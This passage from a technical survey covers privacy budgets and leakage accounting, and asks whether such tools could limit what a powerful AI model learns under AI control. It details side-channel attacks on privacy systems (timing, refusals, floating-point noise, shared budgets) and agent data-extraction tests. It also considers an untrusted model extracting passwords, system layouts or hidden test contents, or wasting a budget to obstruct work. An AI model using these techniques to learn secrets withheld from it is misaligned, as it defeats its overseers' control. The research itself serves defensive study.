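Results varied widely around the average. Quality on coding tasks fell from 0.753 to 0.520, because the planner needed the same files repeatedly and the gatekeeper began to withhold attributes. On data-processing tasks it fell from 1.0 to 0.833. Scores for document work and security incidents rose by 0.133 and 0.185, which the paper explains by attributes from earlier tasks that stayed on the map. A spent budget stops new disclosures, but the planner keeps what it already has. Good plans after the budget has run out are therefore no evidence of privacy, because the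 planner may already have most of what it needs.

The measure also counts only the choice of operations, not whether the work succeeded. The default budgets are somewhat larger than necessary. In another experiment, cutting all of them by a quarter left quality unchanged at 0.801, while halving them reduced it to 0.639.

#### What a count of attributes proves

The researchers ran the matching attack only without budgets, so they did not measure how much the budgets help. Type and role together use 2.5 points and were enough for the attack to reach 78.6 per cent accuracy, so a budget that allows both would not weaken that attack.

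The paper includes a proof that if N files look the same to the planner at first, and one of them has a budget of τ, at least N·e^(−τ) files will still match everything the planner has seen about that file. The proof assumes that revealing an attribute with b possible values uses at least ln b points of the budget, since it can divide the files into b groups. The default settings don't meet this requirement. File type has six possible values, so revealing it would need to use 1.79 points instead of 0.5. Age and sensitivity have three possible values each and would need to use 1.10 points, but age uses 0.5 and sensitivity uses 1.0.

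Correcting the budget deductions would not fix the theorem, because its proof assumes that the b groups are equally large. Suppose a project has 100 files and only one is a store of credentials. Once the planner sees that file's type, only that file matches, but the theorem implies that at least 60 files match with the default deduction and at least 16 with the corrected one.

Six types divide 100 files into at most six groups, so an adversary that sees the type of a randomly chosen file has, on average, at most a 6 per cent chance of naming the file. This limit follows from the number of possible messages, as in the section on budgets in bits. Because it is an average over all files, the adversary could still identify the credentials file with certainty, and that is probably the file the company cares about most.

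If the gatekeeper deducted more points from the budget for rare values, for instance ln 100 ≈ 4.6 points for a type that only one file in 100 has, the deduction would depend on the private files. A refusal could then reveal that a file was unusual.

A per-file limit also does little to protect facts about the whole project. PlanTwin defines total disclosure as the largest amount of budget used on any one file, so a project with 1,000 files can reveal 1,000 budgets' worth of structure. That may be enough to infer that a company is building a payment system. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces such inference but does not eliminate it.

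### ADLER: the leak through rejected drafts

A cloud model can also help write text about a document it never receives. A small model on the user's computer reads the document, while the large cloud model sees only a version the user has approved, often just the question. One way to combine them is speculative decoding, in which the small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model keeps those it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects.

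Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, point out that when a cloud model checks a small model's drafts, the cloud receives more than the user sees. Suppose the document is a bank statement and the user asks whether a transfer of $5,000 is possible. The small model drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". The cloud model, which has the question but not the statement, rejects the draft and writes "It depends on your balance". The final answer doesn't reveal the balance, but the cloud server has already received it in the draft.

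The paper measured this by hiding a random six-digit code in 96 documents and asking for it in half of the sessions. With speculative decoding, the code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of the 48 sessions that asked for it, all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. The paper also gives an extreme case in which the answer is independent of the document but the drafts reveal the whole document.

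If the cloud writes the drafts instead, and the small model uses the document to accept or reject them, each rejection reveals information about the document. A client that ignored the document would accept every suggestion, so a single rejection proves that the client used it. The privacy loss of that event is infinite, even if the document changed the next token's probabilities only slightly.

Yuan and colleagues propose a system called ADLER that works as follows:

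1. The cloud model sends its most likely continuation, along with the probabilities of the 64 likeliest tokens at each position.
2. The user's computer (the client) adjusts these probabilities with the help of the small model and draws each token of the answer itself.
3. As long as the drawn tokens match the cloud's continuation, the client sends nothing.
4. At the first difference, or after eight tokens, the client sends the answer so far and the cloud continues from there.

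Every message to the cloud is therefore the beginning of the answer, cut off at a point that depends only on the answer and the cloud's own replies. The content of the messages thus reveals nothing else about the document, even if a malicious cloud sends false probabilities, but their timing might. In the tests, the researchers could reconstruct the client's messages in all 57,372 recorded transcripts from the answer, the approved text and the cloud's replies.

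### A ledger against a public reference

The answer itself still depends on the document, and the cloud receives the answer. ADLER measures this dependence against a public reference, which is the answer the client would have written from the cloud's probabilities alone. At each position, let p be the reference distribution over the next token. The small model gives each token x a score s(x), based for example on how much likelier the token becomes once the small model has read the document. The client then draws from

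μ(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(λs(x)),

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the document has no influence. The ledger charges the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

charge = Σ μ(x) ln( μ(x)/p(x) ),

in nats. For example, if the reference gives "yes" a probability of 10 per cent and the client raises it to 60 per cent, with the other tokens keeping their relative proportions, the charge is 0.75 nats. Writing one digit of the payment code with certainty, when the reference considers all ten digits equally likely, costs ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

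Before each token, the client picks the largest λ whose charge fits in the remaining budget. When the budget runs out, λ drops to zero and the rest of the answer follows the reference. The user still gets a complete answer, but its later parts are generic. The accounting uses the chain rule, or a Rényi filter for a stricter version of the guarantee.

Unlike the filters described earlier, this ledger can set how much of its budget to use based on the private document, because it compares every run with the same reference distribution. That reference does not depend on the document, and the transcript's distribution is within the budget β of it for every document. The mutual information between document and transcript is therefore at most β for any prior, whereas PAC privacy needs the correct prior to set its noise. A malicious cloud can choose the reference through the probabilities it sends,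 so it may be able to steer the budget use towards digits it wants, but it cannot increase the total.

The limit on guessing follows from the same inequality that Xiao and Devadas use. With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud has at most a 0.34 probability of guessing a random six-digit code. Keeping that probability below one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats, which would make the document almost unusable. For a yes-or-no secret that starts at even odds, a budget of 0.69 nats or more puts no limit on guessing.

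In the test with hidden codes, ADLER did better than these limits require. Without a budget, it wrote the code in 46 of the 48 answers to questions that asked for it, but with a budget of 4 or 16 nats it never did. A six-digit code contains only 13.8 nats, so the 16-nat result is an observation that no theorem guarantees.

#### What a useful answer costs

Yuan and colleagues tested the trade-off on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, with every number hidden from a cloud model of 7 billion parameters. Working alone, a small model of 0.5 billion parameters solved 41 per cent of the problems, and the cloud model solved about 2 per cent. Together, with no limit on the budget, they solved 83 per cent. A small model of 1.5 billion parameters improved from 67 to 85 per cent when it worked with the cloud model. The cloud model solved 92 per cent when it was sent the full problems.

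These answers used 72 nats on average with the smaller model and 52 with the larger one. A finite budget removed most or all of the benefit. The next table shows this for the smaller model, under a stricter scoring rule that also requires the right answer format.

| Budget per answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None of the document used | 1% |
| 16 nats | 1% |
| 32 nats | 6% |
| 64 nats | 49% |
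| No limit (71 nats used on average) | 75% |

The charge is an upper bound on what an answer conveys. Much of the charge comes from the wording of the solution, with number tokens accounting for 30 per cent of it with the smaller model and 43 per cent with the larger one. Even so, the setting that works well does not keep the numbers private, because the answer shows its working with the real figures and the client sends that working to the cloud as it goes along.

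A better option for problems like these is to have the cloud model write a program that takes the hidden numbers as inputs, which the client then runs offline. When the researchers tried this, nothing about the numbers went back to the cloud, and 69 per cent of the answers were correct. Of the 900 programs, 20 crashed and 258 gave a wrong result. ADLER therefore used 52 to 72 nats per answer to gain another 14 to 16 percentage points of accuracy.

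The company with the payroll software could work in the same way, by having the untrusted model write scripts that run only inside the gateway. When a script fails, the model needs details of the error to correct the script, but an error message that depends on the payroll data releases information about that data.

The median answer on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, was short and used far fewer nats than a worked solution. With a budget of 16 nats, the score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.097 for the cloud model alone to 0.157, nearly matching the 0.158 reached with no limit. That budget may be acceptable for a long document in which no single short fact is critical, but it gives no guarantee for a document that contains a payment code.

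### Budgets per document

ADLER's experiments give every answer its own budget, but the information used across answers about one document adds up. Yuan and colleagues therefore advise keeping a running total for each document. At 4 nats per answer, the upper limit on the probability of guessing a six-digit code in the document is 0.34 after one answer, 0.63 after two and 0.89 after three. After four answers, the total is 16 nats and the probability is no longer limited. To keep the limit at 0.34 over 100 answers, each answer could use only 0.04 nats.

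Separate ledgers could be useful in retrieval systems, which search a private collection and base each answer on the passages that best match the question. Suppose the limit is 12 nats and each answer uses 4. With a single ledger for a collection of 1,000 documents, the system would have to stop after three answers. With one ledger per document, it could give three answers about each, or 3,000 in total if every answer drew on only one document.

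However, documents overlap more than payroll records do. If the payment code appears in five files, five ledgers of 12 nats allow a total of 60 nats about the code. The gateway would need a separate ledger for the code and would have to deduct from it whenever an answer drew on any file containing the code. This is feasible for a known code, but not for a fact that nobody has marked as sensitive.

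The choice of passages also leaks information, because a search ranks documents against each other and one document can affect whether the system uses another. Lahjouji and Colaco note that similarity scores may reveal whether a particular document is in a retrieval system's collection, and that an attacker can recover text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent passages. A ledger that counts only the documents used for the final answer misses these leaks.

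ADLER's ledger does not count text that the user approves for the cloud, because the guarantee covers only what the cloud learns beyond that text. In some of its experiments, a search program selected the passages most relevant to the question, up to a fifth of the text, and the cloud received them openly as approved text. Different questions bring up different passages, so five well-chosen questions could reveal an entire document to the cloud while the ledger still read zero. The gateway could count passages by their length, since an n-bit message reveals at most n bits, but even one sentence would exceed a budget of a few nats.

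## Leaks that the accounting does not record

A ledger limits only the information in the releases it counts. ADLER's designers deliberately left approved text out of their ledger, but most gaps in privacy accounting are accidental. For example, designers have overlooked how long a reply takes, or reset a budget every day without limiting the total.

### Running time and the remaining budget

Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011), in *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, found unrecorded leaks in PINQ and Airavat, two systems that let outsiders run their own programs on a private database. Both systems add noise to each program's result and deduct its ε from a budget. But an outsider connected over a network can also see how long the system takes to answer and whether it refuses, and the budget does not count what this reveals.

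Suppose the model sends the gateway a program that reads the payroll table row by row and returns zero for each row. The program pauses for a second at Maria's row if a court has ordered deductions from her wages. The answer is always zero plus noise, which reveals nothing, but the delay reveals whether the court order exists. Airavat's designers knew about this channel and argued that it carried very little data, much as the Orange Book accepted slow covert channels. Haeberlen and colleagues object that even one bit is too much if that bit is the sensitive fact.

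A simple time limit does not fix the problem. The program could spend two milliseconds on every row but finish Maria's immediately if she has an order. A model that knows the number of rows could then tell that the total time was slightly short. The program could also fill the computer's memory at her row, which would slow down everything afterwards.

PINQ also let programs pass information from one row to the next. If Maria has an order, a program could set a flag at her row and return 1 for every row after it. If her row is in the middle of a table of 1,000 rows, her record changes the total by about 500, but the system adds only enough noise to hide a change of one. The program could also respond to her row by running a second query that uses a large part of the budget. The model would then find out about Maria by checking how much of the budget remains.

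Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz that prevents these attacks by restricting what programs can do. Its programming language has no shared variables. Fuzz works out a program's ε from its code before running it, so the amount deducted from the budget cannot depend on the data. Fuzz allots each row a fixed amount of processing time. If the program finishes a row early, Fuzz waits, and if it runs over, Fuzz stops it and uses a default value the analyst supplied in advance.

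The default value adds no privacy loss, because it lies within the range the noise already covers, and changing one record affects only that record's row. The total time depends only on the number of rows, which the system has to treat as public. This makes queries slower. Random delays would give a weaker guarantee, differential privacy only with δ above zero, because a system can delay an answer but cannot send it before the computation has finished.

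Fuzz later turned out to have a timing leak of its own, because processors take longer to do arithmetic with extremely small numbers. Ordinary database software has many more such timing differences. It saves time by skipping conditions that cannot affect a result, and *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes an attack that exploits this in CHORUS, Uber's open-source differential privacy system. If a database evaluates a faulty condition only when an earlier condition is true, an error message reveals that the earlier one was true. The attack used errors and differences in running time to reconstruct millions of values perfectly with a budget below ε = 1.

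### When a refusal reveals something

Suppose the gateway refuses to give any count below five. The model has identified four employees with court orders, and requests the number of people with orders in a group of those four and Maria. The gateway will answer only if Maria also has an order, so either response reveals whether she does. The privacy loss is infinite even if the gateway adds noise to its answers, because it still uses the exact count to decide whether to answer.

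Airavat had a similar flaw. To stop programs from passing information between rows, it cancelled any program that wrote to a shared variable and reported that the query was not differentially private. An attacker could therefore submit a program that wrote to such a variable only if Maria had an order, and the cancellation would reveal that she did. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend using a default value for the affected row and letting the program finish.

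A privacy filter avoids this problem if it decides using only the privacy parameters and earlier replies, because the model could then predict every refusal. Google's service for advertising reports followed this rule. As Ghazi and colleagues describe it, the service tracked a budget for every report and rejected a request if it would put any of its reports over budget. The advertiser had chosen the reports and the ε, so it could have predicted the rejection.

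When the remaining budget depends on private data, the system has to hide its refusals. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) examines one such system, the Attribution API, a draft web standard for measuring whether ads lead to purchases. Each browser stores the ads its user has seen and keeps a privacy budget for each period, such as a week. When the user buys something, the shop requests an encrypted report on the ads that came before the purchase. A separate service combines many reports and releases noisy totals.

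The browser deducts from a week's budget only if the user saw a relevant ad that week, so the remaining budget depends on the user's browsing. Once the budget runs out, the browser sends an empty report. Because the reports are encrypted, the shop cannot see which ones are empty.

### Noise in floating-point arithmetic

Proofs about Laplace noise assume real numbers, but computers usually store numbers with only 53 significant binary digits. The standard way to generate Laplace noise is to take the logarithm of a random number. After rounding, this method never produces some of the values that the computer can store.

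*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that these gaps can reveal the true answer. The noisy count can take only certain values, and the set of possible values when the true headcount is 0 only partly overlaps the set when it is 1. In an example at ε = 1/3, one storable number just above 1.5 could arise only from a true count of 1, and the next storable number up only from a true count of 0.

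Adding more noise does not fix the flaw. At ε = 10^−6, a single answer still ruled out one of two neighbouring databases almost 40 per cent of the time. Mironov used the flaw to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records from PINQ with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total recorded ε below 10^−6. All four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable, including Fuzz.

Rounding the noise before adding it can make the leak worse. If the noise is always a multiple of 2^−32 and two possible true answers differ by 2^−33, no noisy answer is possible under both. Mironov's fix, the snapping mechanism, restricts the true answer to a fixed range, adds carefully generated noise, and then rounds the sum to a multiple of a power of two at least as large as the noise scale. A headcount at ε = 0.01 needs noise with scale 100, so the gateway would round to a multiple of 128. The rounding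 adds an error of at most 64 and negligible privacy loss.

Rounding can also magnify the effect of one record. Mironov gives a sum of about a billion numbers in which raising the first number by 1 raises the computed total by 129. Noise scaled to hide a change of 1 is far too small to hide a change of 129.

*Are We There Yet?* (2021) extended Mironov's floating-point attack to Gaussian noise, including noise used to train neural networks privately. Algorithms that use only whole numbers are immune to this attack, but when the paper tested programs that generate whole-number noise, it found that their running time revealed the size of the noise. Anyone who can measure that time can remove much of the protection. A gateway could avoid this by generating its noise in advance or replying on a fixed schedule.

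### Budgets that start again

A correct ε for one day gives little protection if the budget resets the next day. In 2016 Apple began collecting data on new words and emoji from its users' devices, which add noise before sending anything. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the software's budget rules by decompiling it and observing it as it ran (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Each submission had an ε of 1 or 2. The software allowed a total ε of 16 across the four features that Apple had announced, and it renewed this allowance every day.

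Unused allowance carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 submissions over two days. There was no lifetime limit, so the permitted total after a year was 16 × 365 = 5,840. On Macs, the daily amount was only 6 in practice, because one of the four features did not yet work there.

Apple has since published its parameters in *Differential Privacy*, which lists an ε of 4 for each emoji submission, with one submission per day, and limits of one or two submissions per day for other features. Together, these limits allow a total ε of 38 per day. Because each submission has an ε of 2 to 4, the concentrated rule cannot give a lower total.

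Apple acknowledges that many observations from one user could in theory reveal that user's activity. It attaches no identifiers to the submissions and stores no IP addresses, which makes it harder to link one day's data to the next. A payroll gateway could not rely on these measures if the provider keeps logs of the model's sessions.

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how Apple uses differential privacy for its newer AI features to find popular requests for custom emoji and to identify which artificial emails most resemble real ones on users' devices. The post gives no ε for either use and no limit on the total ε.

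Time-limited budgets are common elsewhere too. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which Damien Desfontaines keeps on his blog, includes these examples:

| Deployment | ε | What the ε covers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows app usage | 1.672 | One user for six hours |
| Wikipedia page views, since 2023 | 0.72 | One user for one day |
| LinkedIn audience queries | 34.9 | One user for one month, per analyst |
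| US broadband coverage | 0.2 | One user, with no time limit |

LinkedIn's system is the only one on the list that answers queries interactively, so it is the most similar to the gateway. It uses ε = 0.15 per query and gives the same answer if an analyst repeats a query on the same day, so averaging those answers does not remove the noise. But the monthly total ε permits a likelihood ratio of about 10^15, and each analyst has a separate allowance.

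In November 2025, OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* introduced a public, searchable table of what each deployment protects and at what ε. These details used to take considerable work to find. Howarth said a version hosted by NIST was planned for around August 2026.

A gateway can safely restart a budget if the secret changes at the same time. If the company replaces the payment code with a new random one, any information the model has about the old code becomes useless, and the new code can have a full budget. Most payroll records do not change like this, so they need a lifetime limit or a stated rate at which their protection weakens, as in gradual privacy expiration.

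### Separate budgets for the same data

The draft Attribution standard gave each advertiser its own budget, on the assumption that separate companies would not normally pool their results. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that the privacy guarantee of these separate budgets can fail even when nobody colludes, and that the privacy loss can grow in proportion to the number of parties.

Unrecorded leaks can occur when measurements influence later data. For example, a shoe shop and a hat shop may both bid to advertise on a news site and adjust their bids after seeing noisy results. The ad a user sees next then depends on both shops' results, and either shop can measure the effect.

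Suppose ten models each receive one randomised answer at ε = 0.1 about whether the last digit of the payment code is odd. Each model changes 1,000 lines of a shared program if its answer is "odd". An eleventh model then asks for a noisy count of the lines changed by each of the other ten, at ε = 0.01 per count. The noise has a standard deviation of only 141 lines, so the counts almost certainly reveal all ten answers. The eleventh model's ledger records a privacy loss of 0.1, but the actual loss for the digit can be about 1.

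The draft included a shared limit on top of the separate budgets, but such a limit breaks the separate guarantees. Suppose two models have their own ledgers and a shared limit of ε = 2. The first model receives a randomised answer about the last digit at ε = 1, and uses up the rest of the shared limit only if the answer is "odd". The second model then makes a small request. If it knows the first model's strategy, it can infer from a refusal that the answer was "odd". The refusal has a privacy loss of 1, but the second model's ledger still records zero.

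Tholoniat and colleagues recommend one budget for all parties, with a guarantee that covers everything they collectively receive. Refusals then depend only on queries and replies that the guarantee already covers. Haeberlen and colleagues had likewise assigned the budget to the database because analysts might collude. They accept that once the budget runs out, the owner must never answer another query about that data.

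A single budget also removes the advantage of opening several accounts, just as it does for colluding copies of a model.

### Using up a shared budget

The disadvantage of a single budget is that one party can exhaust it. Any website can use the Attribution API, so an attacker could register many domains and exhaust people's budgets through them. Honest advertisers would then receive mostly empty reports.

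*Big Bird* presents a budget manager designed to prevent this. It limits how much privacy loss each site that shows ads or sells products can cause. An attacker could get around these quotas by registering more sites, so Big Bird also limits how many quotas a single user action, such as a click, can activate.

In a simplified example, sites share a budget of ε = 2 and each site has a quota of 0.1. An attacker who controls twenty sites could exhaust the budget after a single click. If each click can activate at most two quotas, the attacker needs at least ten clicks from the same user. The damage then depends on how much people use the attacker's sites, and registering more domains does not increase it.

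Tholoniat and colleagues added Big Bird to a Firefox prototype and tested it on real advertising data. Honest advertisers still obtained useful measurements during an attack. The web standards body W3C has added the algorithm to its draft, along with a section on the weaknesses of separate budgets. The risk of exhausted budgets had been delaying the draft's wider review.

The payroll gateway could use a similar rule. A model could obstruct the work by using up the whole budget on pointless questions in the first hour. If each task has a quota and a person must approve new tasks, starting more sessions does not give the model more to waste.

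### Leaks from agent pipelines

A user may see more than an agent's final answer, including what the agent sends to its tools or what the tools return. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, compared these channels in small test agents running on five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The attacker was an ordinary user trying to extract private material that the agent had looked up.

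The ranges in the table run from the least to the most leaky model.

| Channel | Attacks that revealed something | Attacks that revealed everything the agent had looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Inputs sent to tools | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The tests of documents and tools used collections of only five items, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. The leaks through tools also depended on deliberate attacks. Without explicit attempts to extract data, at most 6.7 per cent of requests revealed anything.

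Software that looks for exact copies of private data misses some leaks. The researchers read 200 outputs and judged that 100 contained private information useful to an attacker. Exact matching had missed 12 of those 100 outputs because they reworded or compressed the information.

For a gateway, the repair is to count everything that reaches the untrusted model, including tool results, error messages and rejected drafts.

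### Auditing a claimed bound

An audit tests a privacy guarantee by attacking the system. The auditor chooses two neighbouring datasets and an event, such as the reply "odd", and runs the system many times on each dataset. If the event has probability p on one dataset and p′ on the other, the true ε is at least

ln( (p − δ) / p′ ).

The auditor estimates both probabilities and allows for sampling error.

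Suppose the gateway is supposed to answer questions about the code's last digit at ε = 0.1, which means giving the true answer 52.5 per cent of the time, but a programming error has raised this to 60 per cent. In a test of 10,000 runs with an odd code and 10,000 with an even one, the reply is "odd" about 60 per cent of the time for the odd code and 40 per cent for the even one, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The true ε is therefore at least ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, which is above the claimed 0.1.

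A result below the claimed ε is harder to interpret. Chadha and colleagues note that a large gap may mean the mathematical analysis is too cautious, or that a stronger attack might close it. They audited systems that train several models on separate parts of the data, have them vote on an answer, and add noise to the votes. They could calculate the exact privacy loss for a given pair of vote counts, and it was lower than the standard analysis gave, so at least part of the gap was due to excessive caution. They also let the attacker add a record designed to influence the votes, and found more leakage in systems where such a record could do so more easily.

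Auditing a long interaction is difficult because there are so many possible transcripts. A hundred questions with ten possible answers each allow 10^100 sequences of answers. Chadha and colleagues measured each question separately, rather than whole transcripts, and added the results using Rényi differential privacy. Lower bounds on ordinary (ε, δ) guarantees cannot be combined this way.

The number of runs also limits what an audit can detect. With 10,000 runs on each dataset, an auditor cannot demonstrate an ε above about 8 at 95 per cent confidence, even if the gateway publishes the secret in every run. If a fault reveals the secret once in a million replies, an auditor would need about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

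The auditor also has to test for an event that would reveal the leak. An auditor would quickly find Mironov's floating-point flaw by examining the last binary digits of a noisy count, but would miss it by checking only how often the count exceeded 100. Similarly, an auditor who records answers but not their arrival times cannot detect a program that pauses at Maria's row.

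## Do these tools carry over to limiting what a powerful AI model knows?

AI control is the practice of using powerful models safely without assuming that they share their developers' goals. One way is to keep certain facts from a model. It could use a password to act without permission, a map of the company's computer systems to find the ones worth attacking, or the content of hidden tests to pass them without having the skills or good behaviour they measure. An organisation could meter everything it shows the model and stop when the budget for one of these secrets runs out.

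A search of research preprints in late 2026 found no work that uses a privacy filter or odometer to limit what a powerful AI model knows, although it did not cover forums or the wider web. The closest systems, ADLER and PlanTwin, protect users' privacy. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, mostly covers information flowing out of a model, including what the model can hide in its outputs and when anyone could detect a backdoor in it. It lists no budget for what a model learns.

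The mathematics of budgets would apply to this new use only if six premises hold.

### Every route to the secret is metered

The ledger's total limits what the model knows about the secret only if the gateway's replies are the model's sole source of information about it. Taylor and colleagues include this condition in their theory by requiring each request to be independent of the data, given the transcript so far.

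This premise is hard to satisfy for agents. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that when a model only answered questions, an organisation could enforce privacy in one place by filtering the answer. An agent reads databases, files, tool results and its own notes, and any of these can contain the secret. The secret can also leak through side channels such as response times.

The gateway may also leak if it is a language model. Suppose the company gives a small trusted model the payment code and tells it never to reveal the code. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context, its harmless outputs still carry some information about the secret. Facts about users in a model's memory also showed up in its output on routine tasks. The paper concludes that alignment training and output filters are not enough to protect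 such secrets.

The company can keep a password out of all these channels. A small program stores it and inserts it after the untrusted model has written its command, so no language model reads the password. The layout of a computer system is much harder to keep out, because path names, error messages and source code all reflect it.

### The secret has a defined unit

Differential privacy hides one record, but a fact about a company usually affects many. Suppose the company wants to hide whether its payroll database runs on its own machine or in a supplier's cloud, and 50 of its 1,000 job logs depend on which is true. By group privacy, a release with ε = 0.1 per log guarantees only ε = 50 × 0.1 = 5 for the whole fact. A model that started at even odds could become up to 99.3 per cent sure.

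The model can get close to this limit with one question. It could request the number of logs that mention a network timeout. If the location of the database changes that number by 50, the model can identify the location about 96 per cent of the time, even with Laplace noise of scale 10. The δ term grows even faster. Vadhan gives the δ for k records as k·e^(kε)·δ, so a δ of one in a million per log becomes 0.7 per cent for 50 logs.

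The company could treat the location as a single unit, as it did with the payment code. The gateway would then have to hide a change of 50 in the count. At ε = 0.1 this requires noise with scale 500, which makes a count of 1,000 logs nearly useless. The gateway would also need a list of the logs that the location affects.

#### Why some assumptions are unavoidable

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that no guarantee can cover every possible connection between the secret and the data and still allow useful answers. This result is known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a reply is accurate enough to distinguish a company with 300 salespeople from one with 400, and an adversary already knows that the company is one of these two and that the payment code is odd if it has 300 and even if it has 400. The adversary can then infer from the headcount whether the code is odd,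 although the gateway never used the code to calculate the headcount. For every useful reply, there is some background knowledge that would let an adversary learn something about the secret from it.

Differential privacy avoids this by in effect assuming that records are independent. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) proves that ε-differential privacy is equivalent to limiting the pointwise leakage about each record to ε under every distribution with independent records. Requiring the same limit under all distributions gives "free-lunch privacy", which allows almost no useful answers.

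Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, instead let an expert state the assumptions. The expert chooses three things:

1. The potential secrets, which are statements such as "the database runs in the cloud".
2. The pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart, such as "in the cloud" and "on our own machine".
3. The scenarios, which are probability distributions for how the data arose. Each represents what one possible adversary believes.

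A mechanism M satisfies the definition if, for every reply y, every scenario θ and every chosen pair of secrets s₁ and s₂ that are both possible under θ,

Pr[M(data) = y | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(data) = y | s₂, θ],

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. A reply can therefore change the adversary's odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε, no matter how many records reflect the secret. The pairs can also protect approximate values. For example, they can stop an adversary from distinguishing a salary within 10,000 of some figure from one within 10,000 of a figure 20,000 higher. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) describes a special case that protects properties of a whole dataset, which could include the company's average salary.

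However, the guarantee covers only the scenarios on the list. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that a definition with a single scenario may not protect against attackers who believe something else. The company would have to anticipate what a powerful model might believe about its systems.

#### Pufferfish guarantees may not add up

*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mechanism that leaks nothing when it runs once can reveal everything when it runs twice. In a version with the payment code, the secret is whether the code is odd or even, and all million codes are equally likely. The gateway picks a random decoy of the opposite kind and publishes both numbers, odd one first. If the code is 482917, the pair might be (482917, 105062).

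This pair reveals nothing about whether the real code is odd, because every combination of an odd and an even number is equally likely either way. But if the gateway repeats the procedure with a new decoy, the second pair might be (482917, 770348), and the number that appears in both pairs is the code.

Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish budgets add up only if the mechanism also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy, and they give a method for building such mechanisms. With this method, the gateway runs ordinary differentially private mechanisms and uses the strength of the correlations to convert each ε into a bound on what leaks about the secret. These bounds add up. When correlations are weak, this can be much more efficient than group privacy, which treats every related entry as if the secret determined it completely. The company can then soundly budget a fact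 that affects 50 logs, provided it can model how the fact affects them.

### Releases are random, with known probabilities

Differential privacy is a property of a random procedure, so it gives no useful guarantee for a line of source code that the gateway sends unchanged. Dwork (2011) writes in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that the analyst must accept never having direct access to the raw data. With δ = 0, a reply that is impossible under one dataset must also be impossible under its neighbours and, by repeating this step, under every dataset. If a configuration file contains the line "host = cloud-3", which could not occur if the database ran on the company's own machine, showing that line to the model has an infinite privacy loss.

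Much of what a coding model needs is free text, and Yu and colleagues say that differential privacy is difficult to apply to free text because language has so many dimensions and its meaning is so sensitive to changes. If a trusted language model in the gateway rewrote the text, its output would be random, but nobody would know how much the secret changed the probability of each sentence. ADLER avoids this problem by comparing its probabilities with a public reference.

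The gateway could also send only replies from a fixed list. Suppose it sorts every payroll fault into one of 16 categories and reports the category by randomised response, with each wrong category being equally likely. It then reports the true category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 15). At ε = 0.1 this is 6.9 per cent, barely better than the 6.25 per cent of a random guess. It rises to 33 per cent at ε = 2 and 91 per cent at ε = 5.

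A budget in bits is easier to apply here, because a report that names one of 16 categories reveals at most 4 bits, even with no noise added. A fixed list of categories therefore limits what each report reveals, but the model loses the details that an error message would normally give it.

### One ledger covers all copies, sessions and successors

Cooperating copies of a model need a shared budget, and so do sessions that share memory. Lahjouji and Colaco note that data an agent stores in one session can resurface in another, even for a different user.

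Training a successor on the logs is post-processing, so it cannot by itself increase the privacy loss. But if the company starts a new ledger for each new model, the total loss can exceed the budget set for any one of them. Suppose five successive versions each have a budget of ε = 2 for the payment code, with δ = 0. The total is ε = 10, which raises the limit on the chance of naming the code from about 7 in a million to 2 per cent. Cursor has released new versions of its model as often as every five hours, and at that rate five budgets would last about a day.

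The company can avoid this by keeping one ledger per secret instead of one per model. It then doesn't need to know how many copies exist or which model descends from which. However, other organisations may hold the same secret. If a payroll supplier also knows where the database runs and uses the same model, the company's ledger won't include whatever the supplier reveals to it.

A ledger that covers all future models must also last as long as the secret does. The company can replace a password or a test question when the budget for that secret runs out, but it cannot easily rebuild its computer systems.

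### The budget leaves room for useful work

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) calls the limit behind reconstruction attacks the "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery". This limit applies to every method of protecting data, not only differential privacy.

Encryption can give the intended reader a clear message and an eavesdropper nothing, because only the reader has the key. Dwork points out that in data analysis the analyst and the adversary are the same party. An untrusted model is also both the intended reader and the adversary, so a reply with enough information to help it find a bug gives the adversary the same information.

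Without a limit, ADLER's answers to word problems used roughly 10,000 times the budget that would keep the chance of guessing a six-digit code below one in a thousand. Answers to questions about documents needed less, but Yuan and colleagues still report a median of 10 nats, which would allow up to a 76 per cent chance of guessing the code.

These figures come from tasks in which the model needed the protected text, but many tasks do not require the secret. A model can write a payment script without the payment code, and a developer can improve a classifier using scores from a reusable holdout without seeing the test examples. Debugging a computer system without learning its layout is much harder. Each bug report that identifies one of 16 components can reveal up to 4 bits, so ten such reports could use up a lifetime budget of 40 bits.

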